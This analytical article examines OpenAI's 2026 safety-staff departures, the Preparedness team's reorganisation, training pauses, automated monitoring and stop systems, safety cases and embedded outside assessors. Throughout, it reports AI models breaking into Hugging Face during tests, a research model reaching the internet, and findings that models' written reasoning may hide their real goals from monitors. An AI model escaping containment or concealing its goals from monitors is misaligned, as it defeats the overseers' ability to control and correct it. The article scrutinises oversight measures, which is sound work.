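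Much of the coverage gives only one side. The Next Web admitted it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. It put the denial at the top of its article but left the rest unchanged, so the text still presents the disbanding as fact. CTech included Brockman's explanation but not the denial. It also called AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment predecessors of the Preparedness team, although Preparedness is older than Mission Alignment and did different work.

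The Next Web wrote that decisions about dangerous models now lay with senior people "inside the teams shipping the product". The spokesperson said the research leaders reported to the head of safety, which makes this doubtful. Their staff could still be working in product or research teams, a possibility OpenAI did not address.

According to the same article, Jan Leike, the former co-leader of Superalignment, told the Financial Times that OpenAI was ignoring safety in favour of "shiny products". Leike had used almost the same words when he left in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The newspaper may have been quoting that remark, so the quotation is weak evidence of what he thought about the changes in July 2026.

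### Scandinaro's new job

Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI and now studies the implications of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that go on to do the same. If a model can do much of a research engineer's work, its successor may be built sooner and do that work better. Each round could leave the people testing the models with less time than the one before.

The Next Web called this a narrower job than running Preparedness and, "on most accounts", a harder one. It is narrower because AI self-improvement is only one of the framework's three categories. It may well be harder too, because progress in AI research is difficult to measure. A tester can give a model a biology problem and ask an expert to mark the answer. But to check whether AI has sped up research enough to reach the Critical threshold, someone has to measure how fast OpenAI's whole research effort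 is moving and work out how much of that speed comes from AI.

OpenAI did not name the three research leaders, but Scandinaro may be the one for AI self-improvement, who reports to Jain. If so, he went from overseeing every category to overseeing one. A company worried about self-improvement might well put its most experienced person on it, so his move is not evidence that OpenAI had lost interest in catastrophic risk. But it left open who would look at the risks together.

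### Specialists near the models or a single team

Biological weapons and cyberattacks have little in common, so a virologist who can tell whether a model's laboratory instructions would work may not know whether a flaw the model found in a web server matters. That is a good reason to put each specialist with the engineers who know that side of the model. The specialists would then be involved early, as Mark Chen wanted for safety staff in general.

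A central team can also become isolated. The Next Web, which otherwise criticized the change, wrote that such a team can be where warnings "go to be filed rather than acted on", because the people closest to the models are not the ones assessing them.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published on 20 July 2026, describes a model the company had trained to work on long tasks. When a limited group used the model inside the company, it failed in new ways that the existing pre-release evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, and added monitoring that follows each task from start to finish. It then let some staff use the model again.

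This is good evidence for keeping safety staff near the models, at least for problems that show up in ordinary use. It is less relevant to biological weapons, because employees who use a model to write software will not discover by accident that it can help someone make a pathogen. Testers have to look for that ability deliberately.

The best reason for having one team is that some dangers come from a combination of abilities. If OpenAI is right that a model rated High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment only when it also has long-range autonomy, somebody has to consider both results together. Otherwise, two specialists could each rate the model correctly without either noticing that it required the safeguards. The models that broke into Hugging Face also combined hacking skill with persistence in pursuing a goal by means OpenAI had not intended.

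A single team can also keep the standards consistent. In the invented test, six broken networks out of ten suggested a High capability. The biologists would have to choose their own passing score, and if the two groups rarely spoke, one could end up much more cautious than the other.

Outsiders and employees would also know whom to ask. A former employee told Obsolete in 2025 that details of OpenAI's safety procedures were "very siloed" and that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or who was working on it. But the company had a Preparedness team for much of that period, so having one was not enough to prevent the confusion.

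OpenAI could get some of the benefits of both arrangements by letting specialists run the tests and having the Safety Advisory Group, which already reviews reports from every category, compare the results. But the group relies on what the specialists write down, so it might never hear about a doubt that colleagues on one team would have mentioned to each other informally. Its chair would have to know enough about each subject to ask what was missing. Agarwal used to chair the group, and OpenAI has not said who does now.

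Neither arrangement helps if executives hear a warning and go ahead anyway. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a republished New York Times report, describes two employees who emailed top executives to warn that security around the company's models was inadequate, months before the models escaped from testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. But these employees had found the weakness and told people senior enough to fix it, so a different team structure would have helped only if it had given someone the power to delay the tests.

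## Why people left: stated reasons and rival explanations

Bakalar, Achiam, Heidecke and Agarwal left OpenAI around July 2026, and none is known to have blamed a disagreement with the company. Press coverage and OpenAI's statements suggest three explanations: pressure to release products quickly, a reorganisation, and a change of leadership before the stock market listing.

Earlier in the year, two other employees resigned and named the decisions that led them to do so, and OpenAI dismissed a third who had opposed one of its plans. None of the three led an alignment team, so their cases do not explain why the safety leaders left, but they are useful examples of departures with documented reasons.

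### Zoë Hitzig and advertising

Researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned on 9 February 2026 after OpenAI introduced advertisements in ChatGPT. She gave her reasons in a New York Times essay, "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit". In two years at the company, she had guided safety policies and helped shape how it built and priced its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026).

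Hitzig accepted that models are expensive to run and that advertising brings in money, but she worried about what users had already told ChatGPT. They had confided medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs, creating what she called an "archive of human candor". She thought that advertising built on this archive could let OpenAI manipulate those users. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* adds that she did not expect the company to keep its promises.

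A search engine can show an advertisement for running shoes to someone searching for them. Months of chatbot conversations about a user's fear of illness may also reveal when that user is most anxious and what reassures them. OpenAI could promise never to use this information to sell anything, but keeping that promise would mean giving up more revenue as the business came to depend on advertising. But advertising may also let OpenAI offer ChatGPT to people who cannot afford a subscription. Whether or not Hitzig was right to object, her reason for leaving is clear because she named the decision and explained her objection herself.

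### Caitlin Kalinowski and the Pentagon agreement

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics and consumer hardware at OpenAI, announced her resignation on 7 March, just after the company agreed to make its models available on the US Defense Department's classified networks. In a post on X, she wrote that AI had an important role in national security. But according to Reuters' *OpenAI Robotics head resigns after deal with Pentagon* (2026), she described surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight, and weapons that kill without human authorisation, as "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". She also expressed "deep respect" for Sam Altman.

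daily.dev's *OpenAI robotics lead Caitlin Kalinowski quits in response to Pentagon deal*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, says Kalinowski objected that the company had announced the deal before defining the guardrails. OpenAI replied that the agreement offered a responsible way to use AI for national security and that it had red lines against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Both sides named the same two dangers but disagreed about whether OpenAI had done enough work on them before committing. The order matters because a company that settles its limits first can still refuse a contract that violates them. Refusing after an announcement would be more embarrassing and probably more expensive.

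The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic at the start of the week, after negotiations between them failed, and OpenAI had taken over the contract by the end of that week, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s robotics chief quits over the Pentagon deal* (2026). That supports Kalinowski's complaint about haste, although OpenAI may have been considering such work for longer. She had worked on hardware at OpenAI for 16 months.

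### Ryan Beiermeister and "adult mode"

OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president of product policy, in January 2026. She had opposed "adult mode", a planned feature that would let ChatGPT produce erotic material. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissal in February, the same week Hitzig resigned.

OpenAI said Beiermeister had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex. She called the allegation "absolutely false", according to the US radio station KFGO's summary of the Journal's report. OpenAI also said her dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised at work.

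Beiermeister's opposition to adult mode is documented, but the reason for her dismissal is disputed. The order of events is consistent with both a genuine complaint and one used as a pretext to remove a critic. The details that would help distinguish the two are not public, including when the colleague complained, who investigated, and whether the people who decided to dismiss her were also responsible for adult mode.

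A similar dispute followed in October, when three safety researchers called OpenAI's stated reasons for firing them a pretext and OpenAI denied it, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

### Pressure to ship

In August WIRED published *The Safety Reckoning Inside OpenAI*, for which it interviewed current and former employees. The article is the main reporting behind the idea that pressure to release products drove safety staff away. Employees can describe meetings and deadlines that outsiders don't see, but unhappy employees may be more willing to talk to a reporter. Also, pressure that many employees felt may not be why a particular person left.

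David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, gave the clearest account under his own name. He resigned in early October with an essay in The Atlantic. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 reported in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) that he had led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. He therefore knew both the company's written rules and what happened when a launch was near.

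Robinson wrote that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error", an approach the company calls iterative deployment. It releases a product, looks for problems and then improves the safeguards. He argued that this method "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports that he gave the Hugging Face break-in as an example.

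He did not think better rules or new laws would be enough. He said employees who were always rushing towards the next release could not be as careful as the technology required. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted AI laboratories to run more like nuclear plants. The comparison is apt for a model that could cause severe harm the first time its safeguards fail, because it would then be too late to learn from the mistake. It is weaker for ordinary faults, such as a chatbot that lectures its users, which a company may only discover by letting people use the product. OpenAI responded that it continued to improve its safety measures.

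Some readers were sceptical of Robinson's motives. One wanted anyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience to disclose how many shares they own and how many they have sold. Money may well affect when people leave, because employees with valuable shares can afford to give up a salary. Heidecke, Agarwal and Achiam, who had all been at OpenAI for at least five years, may have been able to do so. Bakalar, who stayed for less than a year, probably had less wealth to rely on. But wealth only makes leaving easier, and a rich employee's criticism of a safety procedure can still be correct.

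Robinson's essay is strong evidence of why he left and useful evidence about conditions on the safety team, but it is much weaker evidence about the four people who left three months before him. Of those four, Heidecke was probably the most exposed to launch deadlines, because his staff assessed models before release. Agarwal would have faced them too in her work on safeguards. Achiam's last job was mainly research, writing and discussion, and he wrote that he had no particular reason for leaving. Bakalar had said publicly that developers do better when they go more slowly, but it is not known whether OpenAI ever overrode her advice because of a deadline.

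Pressure also does not easily explain the timing. Jan Leike complained in 2024 that products had taken priority over safety, and OpenAI had reportedly cut its testing from months to days by April 2025. Many people stayed through both. If pressure explains the cluster of exits in July 2026, either it had grown worse or several people reached their limit at about the same time. Mark Chen wrote in a memo that month that release cycles had become much shorter, which gives some support to the first possibility.

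Concern about speed was also common among people who did not leave. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. An employee who thinks the company is moving too fast can resign, or stay and argue for slowing down.

### Reorganisation

OpenAI's explanation applies mainly to Heidecke. The company said he decided to leave while it was moving safety work closer to research. Two days after the news broke, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) described his exit as part of a larger leadership shake-up. The timing fits that account, and the merger changed the organisation around him.

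However, if Heidecke left because he thought the merger would weaken safety, he left over both the reorganisation and safety. OpenAI's statement does not rule this out.

Chris Malone, who ran OpenAI's data centres, more clearly lost authority before he left. He had reported to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, but a reorganisation put him under vice-president Sachin Katti. OpenAI then divided his responsibilities among at least three people. He left in August after 17 months, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues*.

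TechRadar reports that OpenAI confirmed Malone's exit and said separately that it had "recently reorganized" its infrastructure teams. 24matins' *OpenAI secoué par une vague de départs au sommet* (2026) presents this as OpenAI explaining that his departure resulted from the reshuffle. OpenAI did not quite give that reason, though it is a reasonable inference because Malone had lost much of his job. The same inference has less support in Heidecke's case, because the reports do not establish which of his duties he would have kept.

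OpenAI had also been closing projects since the spring. Fidji Simo, the second most senior executive after Altman, told staff in March that the company should not be "distracted by side quests", according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026). In April several people who led such projects left, including Bill Peebles, who ran the video generator Sora, and Kevin Weil, who ran OpenAI for Science. The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI* described a company concentrating on ChatGPT and on selling access to its models, and shutting down exploratory work that did not help its business customers.

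Achiam's case partly resembles these. OpenAI closed his team and gave him a new job with one named colleague, and he left less than six months later. An executive who wants to sell software to companies could see a small team that studies the distant future as a side quest. But OpenAI never described Mission Alignment or the chief futurist's work that way. It also hired Dean Ball at almost the same time to start a new team on overlapping subjects, so it had evidently not lost interest in them.

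The reorganisation is only a possible explanation for Agarwal's departure. She had worked on the governance of dangerous models, and OpenAI was restructuring that work in the month she left, but the company has not linked the restructuring to her departure. There is even less evidence connecting the merger to Bakalar's departure, because no report identifies her team. The company's remark that nobody owned ethics did not describe a recent change, so it cannot explain why Bakalar left in July in particular.

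### New leadership before the listing

On 14 August Axios reported that strategy explained OpenAI's recent personnel changes better than the constant movement of talent between AI companies did. Brockman was building a leadership team that he hoped would overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses. One source called him "a founder in founder mode". Another said people saw the departures as a "long-overdue clearing of underperforming leadership".

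The commercial exits fit this account best, because a company that wants to improve its sales before going public might well replace its revenue chief. Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, was leaving after less than a year. She wrote that she had made a "difficult decision" to pursue other opportunities, according to Axios' *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence* (2026). OpenAI immediately named as her successor Dali Rajic, who had been president and chief operating officer of the cybersecurity company Wiz. Brockman praised Dresser for leading the revenue team through a formative period and said that Rajic would turn what it had learned into "repeatable execution".

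Other commercial exits fit less well. Brad Lightcap, the former chief operating officer, announced on 11 August that he was leaving to "start something new" and said he was "not going far" (Forlini, 2026, *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker*). OpenAI had already moved him to a new joint venture aimed at business customers, so his move out of the central leadership may have begun some time earlier. Simo went on medical leave in April, which is not evidence of poor performance. She left her post in July and remained an adviser. Kate Rouch, the chief marketing officer, also gave up her role for health reasons, according to *OpenAI hired a wave of powerful female executives* (Hinchliffe, 2026).

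It is unclear whom the anonymous source meant by "underperforming leadership". The remark could cover the heads of ethics and safety and the chief futurist, whom Axios mentions in the same sentence as Dresser and Lightcap. It may also refer only to sales and operations, since the article discusses the safety exits separately, after the material about Brockman's plans for the business. There is no specific evidence that Bakalar, Achiam, Heidecke or Agarwal performed badly, and one unnamed person's judgement would be a poor basis for saying so. OpenAI publicly thanked Heidecke and Bakalar, but companies usually do that whatever they think of someone.

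The sentence is also misleading about the dates. It places Dresser's exit in the same week as Lightcap's announcement, "along with" the exits of the other three. But Achiam and Heidecke had announced their exits to colleagues or the public more than a month earlier, and Bakalar left in July, though news of her departure appeared that week.

The difference in how OpenAI filled the posts is another reason to separate the two groups. OpenAI had an experienced executive ready to take Dresser's job. In July it appointed an interim head of Safety Systems and started looking for a permanent one, and Bakalar reportedly had no successor. If Brockman planned to replace weak leaders with stronger ones, he was much better prepared in sales than in safety or ethics. A company might instead leave a post empty because it does not value the work, or because it wants to save money before a listing. 24matins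 reports that Altman was reorganising OpenAI to cut costs and favour profitable activities. That could explain the unfilled ethics post, but saving one salary would make little difference to a company with losses in the billions.

TechRadar wrote that Brockman had denied Axios's account, but the quotation it gives is a weak denial. Brockman told The Wall Street Journal that because of the attention on OpenAI, "every departure gets scrutinized in a way that it doesn't otherwise". He could believe that even if he had planned some of the changes himself.

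If the purpose was to reassure investors, the exits at first worried them instead, according to TechCentral.ie's *Departure of OpenAI top executives causes unrest among investors ahead of IPO* (2026). The article reported that observers blamed a "pressure cooker" culture for the turnover, and that Dresser might have given up substantial pay by leaving so soon. On this account, the pressure that reportedly drove out safety staff may have driven out commercial executives too, so pressure to release models and preparations for a listing may be parts of the same explanation. OpenAI could have been releasing models faster because it needed revenue before a listing, and merging its teams because releases had become so frequent.

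### Whether safety leaders left faster than other executives

Several outlets have counted senior exits from OpenAI, and they use different definitions.

| Outlet | Period | Number | Whom it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Next Web | 2025 | At least 12 | Senior executives |
| 智东西 | April to 13 July 2026 | At least 11 | Senior executives and heads of important projects |
| Business Insider, cited by TechRadar | January to 21 August 2026 | 13 | Senior departures |
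| The Next Web, cited by TechRadar | April to about the end of August 2026 | 7 | Senior departures and replacements |

The count depends heavily on the definition. Counting from April, The Next Web found seven changes in about five months, while the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 found at least 11 in three and a half. Business Insider counted Malone as the year's 14th senior departure. Thirteen exits by 21 August is a rate of about 20 a year, compared with at least 12 in 2025. Turnover therefore probably rose, but the two figures come from different outlets, which may not have counted the same kinds of people.

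智东西's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026) is the most useful source for comparing safety departures with those elsewhere in the company, because it names most of the people it counts. Two of the 11, Heidecke and Achiam, had worked in safety. The others mostly ran products, research projects or infrastructure, and three of them left the Stargate data-centre project for Meta. The article appeared before Bakalar's and Agarwal's exits became widely known. Adding those two, along with Lightcap, Dresser and Malone, gives 16 people, four of whom worked on safety, ethics or the company's mission.

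Such people made up a quarter of the exits. If they also held a quarter of the senior posts, they left at the same rate as everyone else, but if they held only a tenth, they left at about three times that rate. OpenAI does not publish a list of its senior posts, so there is no reliable way to know what share they held.

Choosing which safety posts to count after seeing who left can exaggerate the rate of departures. A list of the four people who left plus Dylan Scandinaro, who gave up running Preparedness but stayed at OpenAI, would show four of five safety leaders leaving in about a month. But that list omits Mia Glaese and Saachi Jain, who stayed and took on more responsibility, and other managers whose names are not public. It also includes a futurist and an ethicist. Of the four who left, only Heidecke and perhaps Agarwal were working directly on the safety of models.

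Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left. This is a turnover rate, since it compares the leavers with the size of the original group, but it covers ordinary staff as well as leaders. Without a matching rate for the rest of OpenAI, it cannot show that safety staff were leaving faster than their colleagues. It does make the exits of July 2026 look less like a sudden change.

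The counts may miss some safety departures. Dresser and Lightcap announced theirs, but the press did not report Bakalar's until August. Titles are also a poor guide to who counts as an executive. Reuters called Kalinowski the head of robotics and consumer hardware, but Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) described her as a member of technical staff. An outlet that counted only chief officers and vice-presidents could leave her out.

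Other AI companies were also losing people. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher, left Anthropic the same week Hitzig resigned, warning in a letter that "the world is in peril". Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four prominent exits from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in about a week. Some of OpenAI's turnover may therefore reflect industry-wide conditions, such as competition for staff and growing unease about the technology.

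None of the counts reflects how long people had worked at OpenAI. Dresser and Bakalar had been there less than a year, and Malone 17 months. Heidecke had been there about five years, Agarwal about six and Achiam nine. OpenAI could hire an experienced revenue chief from another company, but it would be harder to find an outsider who knew how its safety procedures had developed and why it had chosen particular safeguards.

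## Who could slow or stop a model after the departures

After losing many experienced people, OpenAI still restricted or paused work on its most advanced models several times between July and October 2026, and it decided against releasing one of them. Its leaders could evidently still stop a model. It is harder to establish whether an employee could have persuaded them to do so.

### The pauses

OpenAI described its first three measures in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, and the September pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. CBS News reported the decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

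| Date in 2026 | Trigger | What OpenAI stopped or restricted |
|---|---|---|
| July, after the Hugging Face break-in | The break-in | Frontier models running in research clusters on jobs that could execute code or use tools able to reach the internet |
| After 7 August | Preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might be Critical for cybersecurity | Astra jobs that did not yet meet OpenAI's strictest security standard |
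| Two weeks, announced on 18 August | The break-in, the evidence about Astra and rapid progress in OpenAI's own research | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment |
| 20 September to 1 October | A research model gained limited access to the internet | Training and evaluation of the most capable models |
| Reported on 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety | The model's release |

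In August OpenAI slowed work on Astra but did not halt it. Some training and tests already met the security standard and continued, while "a significant number" of jobs were still waiting on 18 August. The company moved safety and alignment work to the more secure environments first. It also extended its monitoring of Astra beyond training and tests to any use of tools.

This was less than the halt that the Preparedness Framework promised for a Critical model without adequate safeguards. Until 1 September, OpenAI could reply that its evidence was only preliminary. That day, its *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first model to receive that rating, and needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI could still reply that it was working out those safeguards. OpenAI itself decided which safeguards would be enough and whether Astra had them.

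During the two-week pause, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold but continued smaller-scale training to check its models' behaviour and safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Anthropic argued its guardrails already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Sam Altman told the newsletter writer Alex Heath that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", so the company may have had reason to slow down even without the break-in.

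The September pause is the best evidence that OpenAI had improved. In late May, the company had seen something similar and missed its significance. When a research model got online in September, OpenAI stopped its most advanced training for 11 days. It also stopped evaluations, which was sensible because the Hugging Face break-in had happened during a test. The network controls OpenAI had started adding in August had not been enough to keep the model offline, but this time someone with authority acted on the warning.

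It is unclear who that was. The August post names no person or committee behind the earlier measures either. Altman could have ordered them, or approved a proposal from the research leaders. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that the board's Safety and Security Committee was already overseeing the review of the break-in by 24 July, so the committee may also have pressed for them.

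It is also not known whether any employee asked for a pause. Executives would have found it hard to ignore a break-in, a Critical test result or a model that had got online. The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is more useful for judging the company's reviews, because OpenAI compared a new model with a safety standard and found that the model fell short.

OpenAI was also under intense public scrutiny and may have paused partly to reassure customers, regulators and future shareholders. It said the tighter security caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But a company in crisis has reasons for caution that may not last. A harder test would be whether a single researcher's doubt could stop a run when OpenAI was not in crisis.

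The finding about Astra came about a week after OpenAI reportedly disbanded the Preparedness team, so people were still testing for dangerous capabilities and executives were still acting on the results. However, much of the testing may have happened before any change to the team.

### Stopping a run without asking an executive

Under the Preparedness Framework, staff below the chief executive could only advise against a release. In August OpenAI gave some of them more direct power over training and testing. Its automated monitoring examines a model's actions and any reasoning it writes down, and the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects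 them to pause the work.

Under the new procedure, anyone who wants a run to continue has to show that the alert is wrong, and doubt is a reason to stop. Normally, a safety researcher who wants to delay a launch has to convince an executive that the model is dangerous. But the research team helps to judge whether the alert is wrong, and it has an interest in finishing the run. OpenAI did not explain what happens if the researchers dismiss an alert and the safety team disagrees, although the word "conclusively", taken literally, favours the safety team.

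The power covers only training and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol, and all tool use by Astra. It does not let anyone hold back a release. An automated alert triggers it, rather than an employee's own concern, which makes it easier to use because an engineer who responds to an alert is following a procedure and doesn't have to confront a manager.

But the teams cannot respond to something the monitoring has missed. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted research, some of it by Anthropic's scientists, showing that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its real goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make such concealment less likely. OpenAI also estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models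 it covers, which would make it tempting to cut once public attention moves elsewhere.

On 9 November OpenAI introduced a faster way to stop a job. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that connects every research job in which a model produces output. The system halts the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and the output also stops if the system itself fails. Under the August targets, that decision could come an hour after the monitoring picks up a problem, because the targets allow half an hour for the alert and another half hour for the check.

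By OpenAI's estimate of how early its current monitoring would have raised the alarm in July, a response within an hour would have been fast enough. In one situation, OpenAI no longer waits for a person to decide. The work stops automatically if the monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

### Safety cases and the November reviews

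Besides an emergency stop for when something went wrong, OpenAI needed a way to decide whether a training run should go ahead at all. On 28 September, during the second pause, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that a company should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a written, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases.

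Suppose a team wants to resume training a model that is good at hacking. The team's safety case might claim the run will not harm anyone outside the company, because the model cannot reach the internet and staff would notice and stop it in time if it did. To support both parts of this claim, the team could hire experts to attack the sealed environment and stage a false emergency to measure how quickly staff respond. A reviewer might then notice that the experts worked with an older, weaker model, so their failure to break out proves little about the new one. Without a written case, the reviewer would first have to work out what the team was assuming.

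OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation would be difficult, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. The September guidelines covered technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and the investigation of misalignment incidents. The company was still writing a framework to turn them into fixed practice.

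On 18 November OpenAI described its safeguards for three stages: research, staff use and release. During research, models train without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the barriers around them. A model then has to pass one review before staff can use it and another before its release. When only staff will use a model, OpenAI concentrates on testing its alignment and monitoring it closely. When it releases a model, it also has to protect against misuse by large numbers of people.

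The review before staff use fills a gap in OpenAI's earlier rules. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, its May 2026 document on legal duties in California and the European Union, applied to released models. It covered internal models only in some cases, for the risk that a model would circumvent oversight. OpenAI never meant to release the more capable of the models that broke into Hugging Face in July. Reviewing a model earlier also gives a worried researcher a chance to object before hundreds of colleagues depend on it, when a delay would be less disruptive.

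The reviews will achieve little if nobody can reject a model. If the managers who want a launch also judge the safety case, its authors may end up justifying a decision those managers have already made. This is a practical concern because the July merger put Safety Systems under an executive who was also responsible for research. Outsiders could learn a lot from how many models reviewers send back and the reasons they give.

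### Whether ethics has a place in the reviews

The new reviews overlap with Chloé Bakalar's work mainly in alignment. If a test shows that a model deceives or manipulates people, the model has an ethical fault as well as a technical one.

An alignment test compares a model with what its developers intended. If a hypothetical chatbot told users it was conscious, for example, the company might decide that it should call the question unresolved instead. A reviewer could then measure how often it does, but the test would not show whether that answer is good for a lonely user, who might be harmed even if the chatbot gave it every time.

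A misuse review would probably miss the problem too, because someone who becomes dependent on a chatbot is not misusing it. The harm is also far too small to fall under the Preparedness Framework. An ethicist could still influence the chatbot through the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave, but there is no sign that the company has given an ethicist a role in the reviews.

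OpenAI could add a question to each safety case about who might suffer if the model behaves exactly as intended. The main objection is that ethical questions rarely have a passing score, so a reviewer could block every launch or approve anything, depending on how strong their views are. OpenAI could avoid this by requiring the product team to answer ethical objections in writing before a launch, without giving the objector a veto.

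### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In the autumn, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October, the day the second pause ended. It reported that OpenAI accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. They published an open letter on 8 October, and OpenAI defended the dismissals the next day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

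OpenAI said the three had broken its policies on sensitive information and denied that it had fired them for speaking out. It gave no further details, but said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, also includes Korbak's account. He said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator that OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and he replied that talking to METR was his job.

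Balesni had worked on OpenAI's commitments to keep AI systems open to human monitoring. The letter described him as careful to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed that OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, linked the dismissals to the investigation of the break-in and reported that OpenAI had responded to the letter with both an internal memo and a public statement.

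Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak's job could have required him to talk to METR, and he could still have told it something a policy prohibited him from sharing. To judge this, an outsider would need to know which policy OpenAI applied, what information the researchers shared, and whether the company had tolerated the same conduct in others. OpenAI may have legal or privacy reasons for not explaining, but without an explanation, the remaining staff have to guess where the limits are.

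In their letter, the researchers wrote that the company's communications about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak and operate" in ways that had been normal until the week before. Colleagues could become afraid even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals. An employee who works with outside evaluators and does not know what the three did wrong may decide to share less.

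Such fear would affect safety cases more than automated alerts, because a safety case needs a reviewer who will tell colleagues that their evidence is poor, while responding to an alert takes little courage. The researchers also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors into the company. Outsiders would have less to lose by delivering bad news, but they would need employees who were willing to talk to them.

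### What the embedded assessors can do

Altman had made that promise on 12 September, after Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as an employee. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations to work inside the company as embedded assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and OpenAI's announcement describe the terms. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

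| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far; a test of its monitoring is also planned | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, without payment from OpenAI; one public report |
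| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

The assessors can publish their findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. It can ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind a conclusion, though not simply because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the missing evidence affects the conclusion, but readers could not check whether Apollo had drawn the right conclusion from it.

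Transluce has a stricter limit because it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will examine at least one. The public could therefore learn nothing from Transluce about the kind of model that caused most of the trouble in July. The board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full, unredacted findings, so it could act on a problem that OpenAI keeps out of the public report. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee.

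Critics were most concerned about the assessors' contact with employees. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI approves in advance which employees can speak to Apollo. If anyone else approaches the assessors, OpenAI has to be involved before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that interviewing employees helps outsiders find their blind spots.

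After the October dismissals, an employee might well hesitate to raise a concern if the company would hear about the conversation first. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not approved, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

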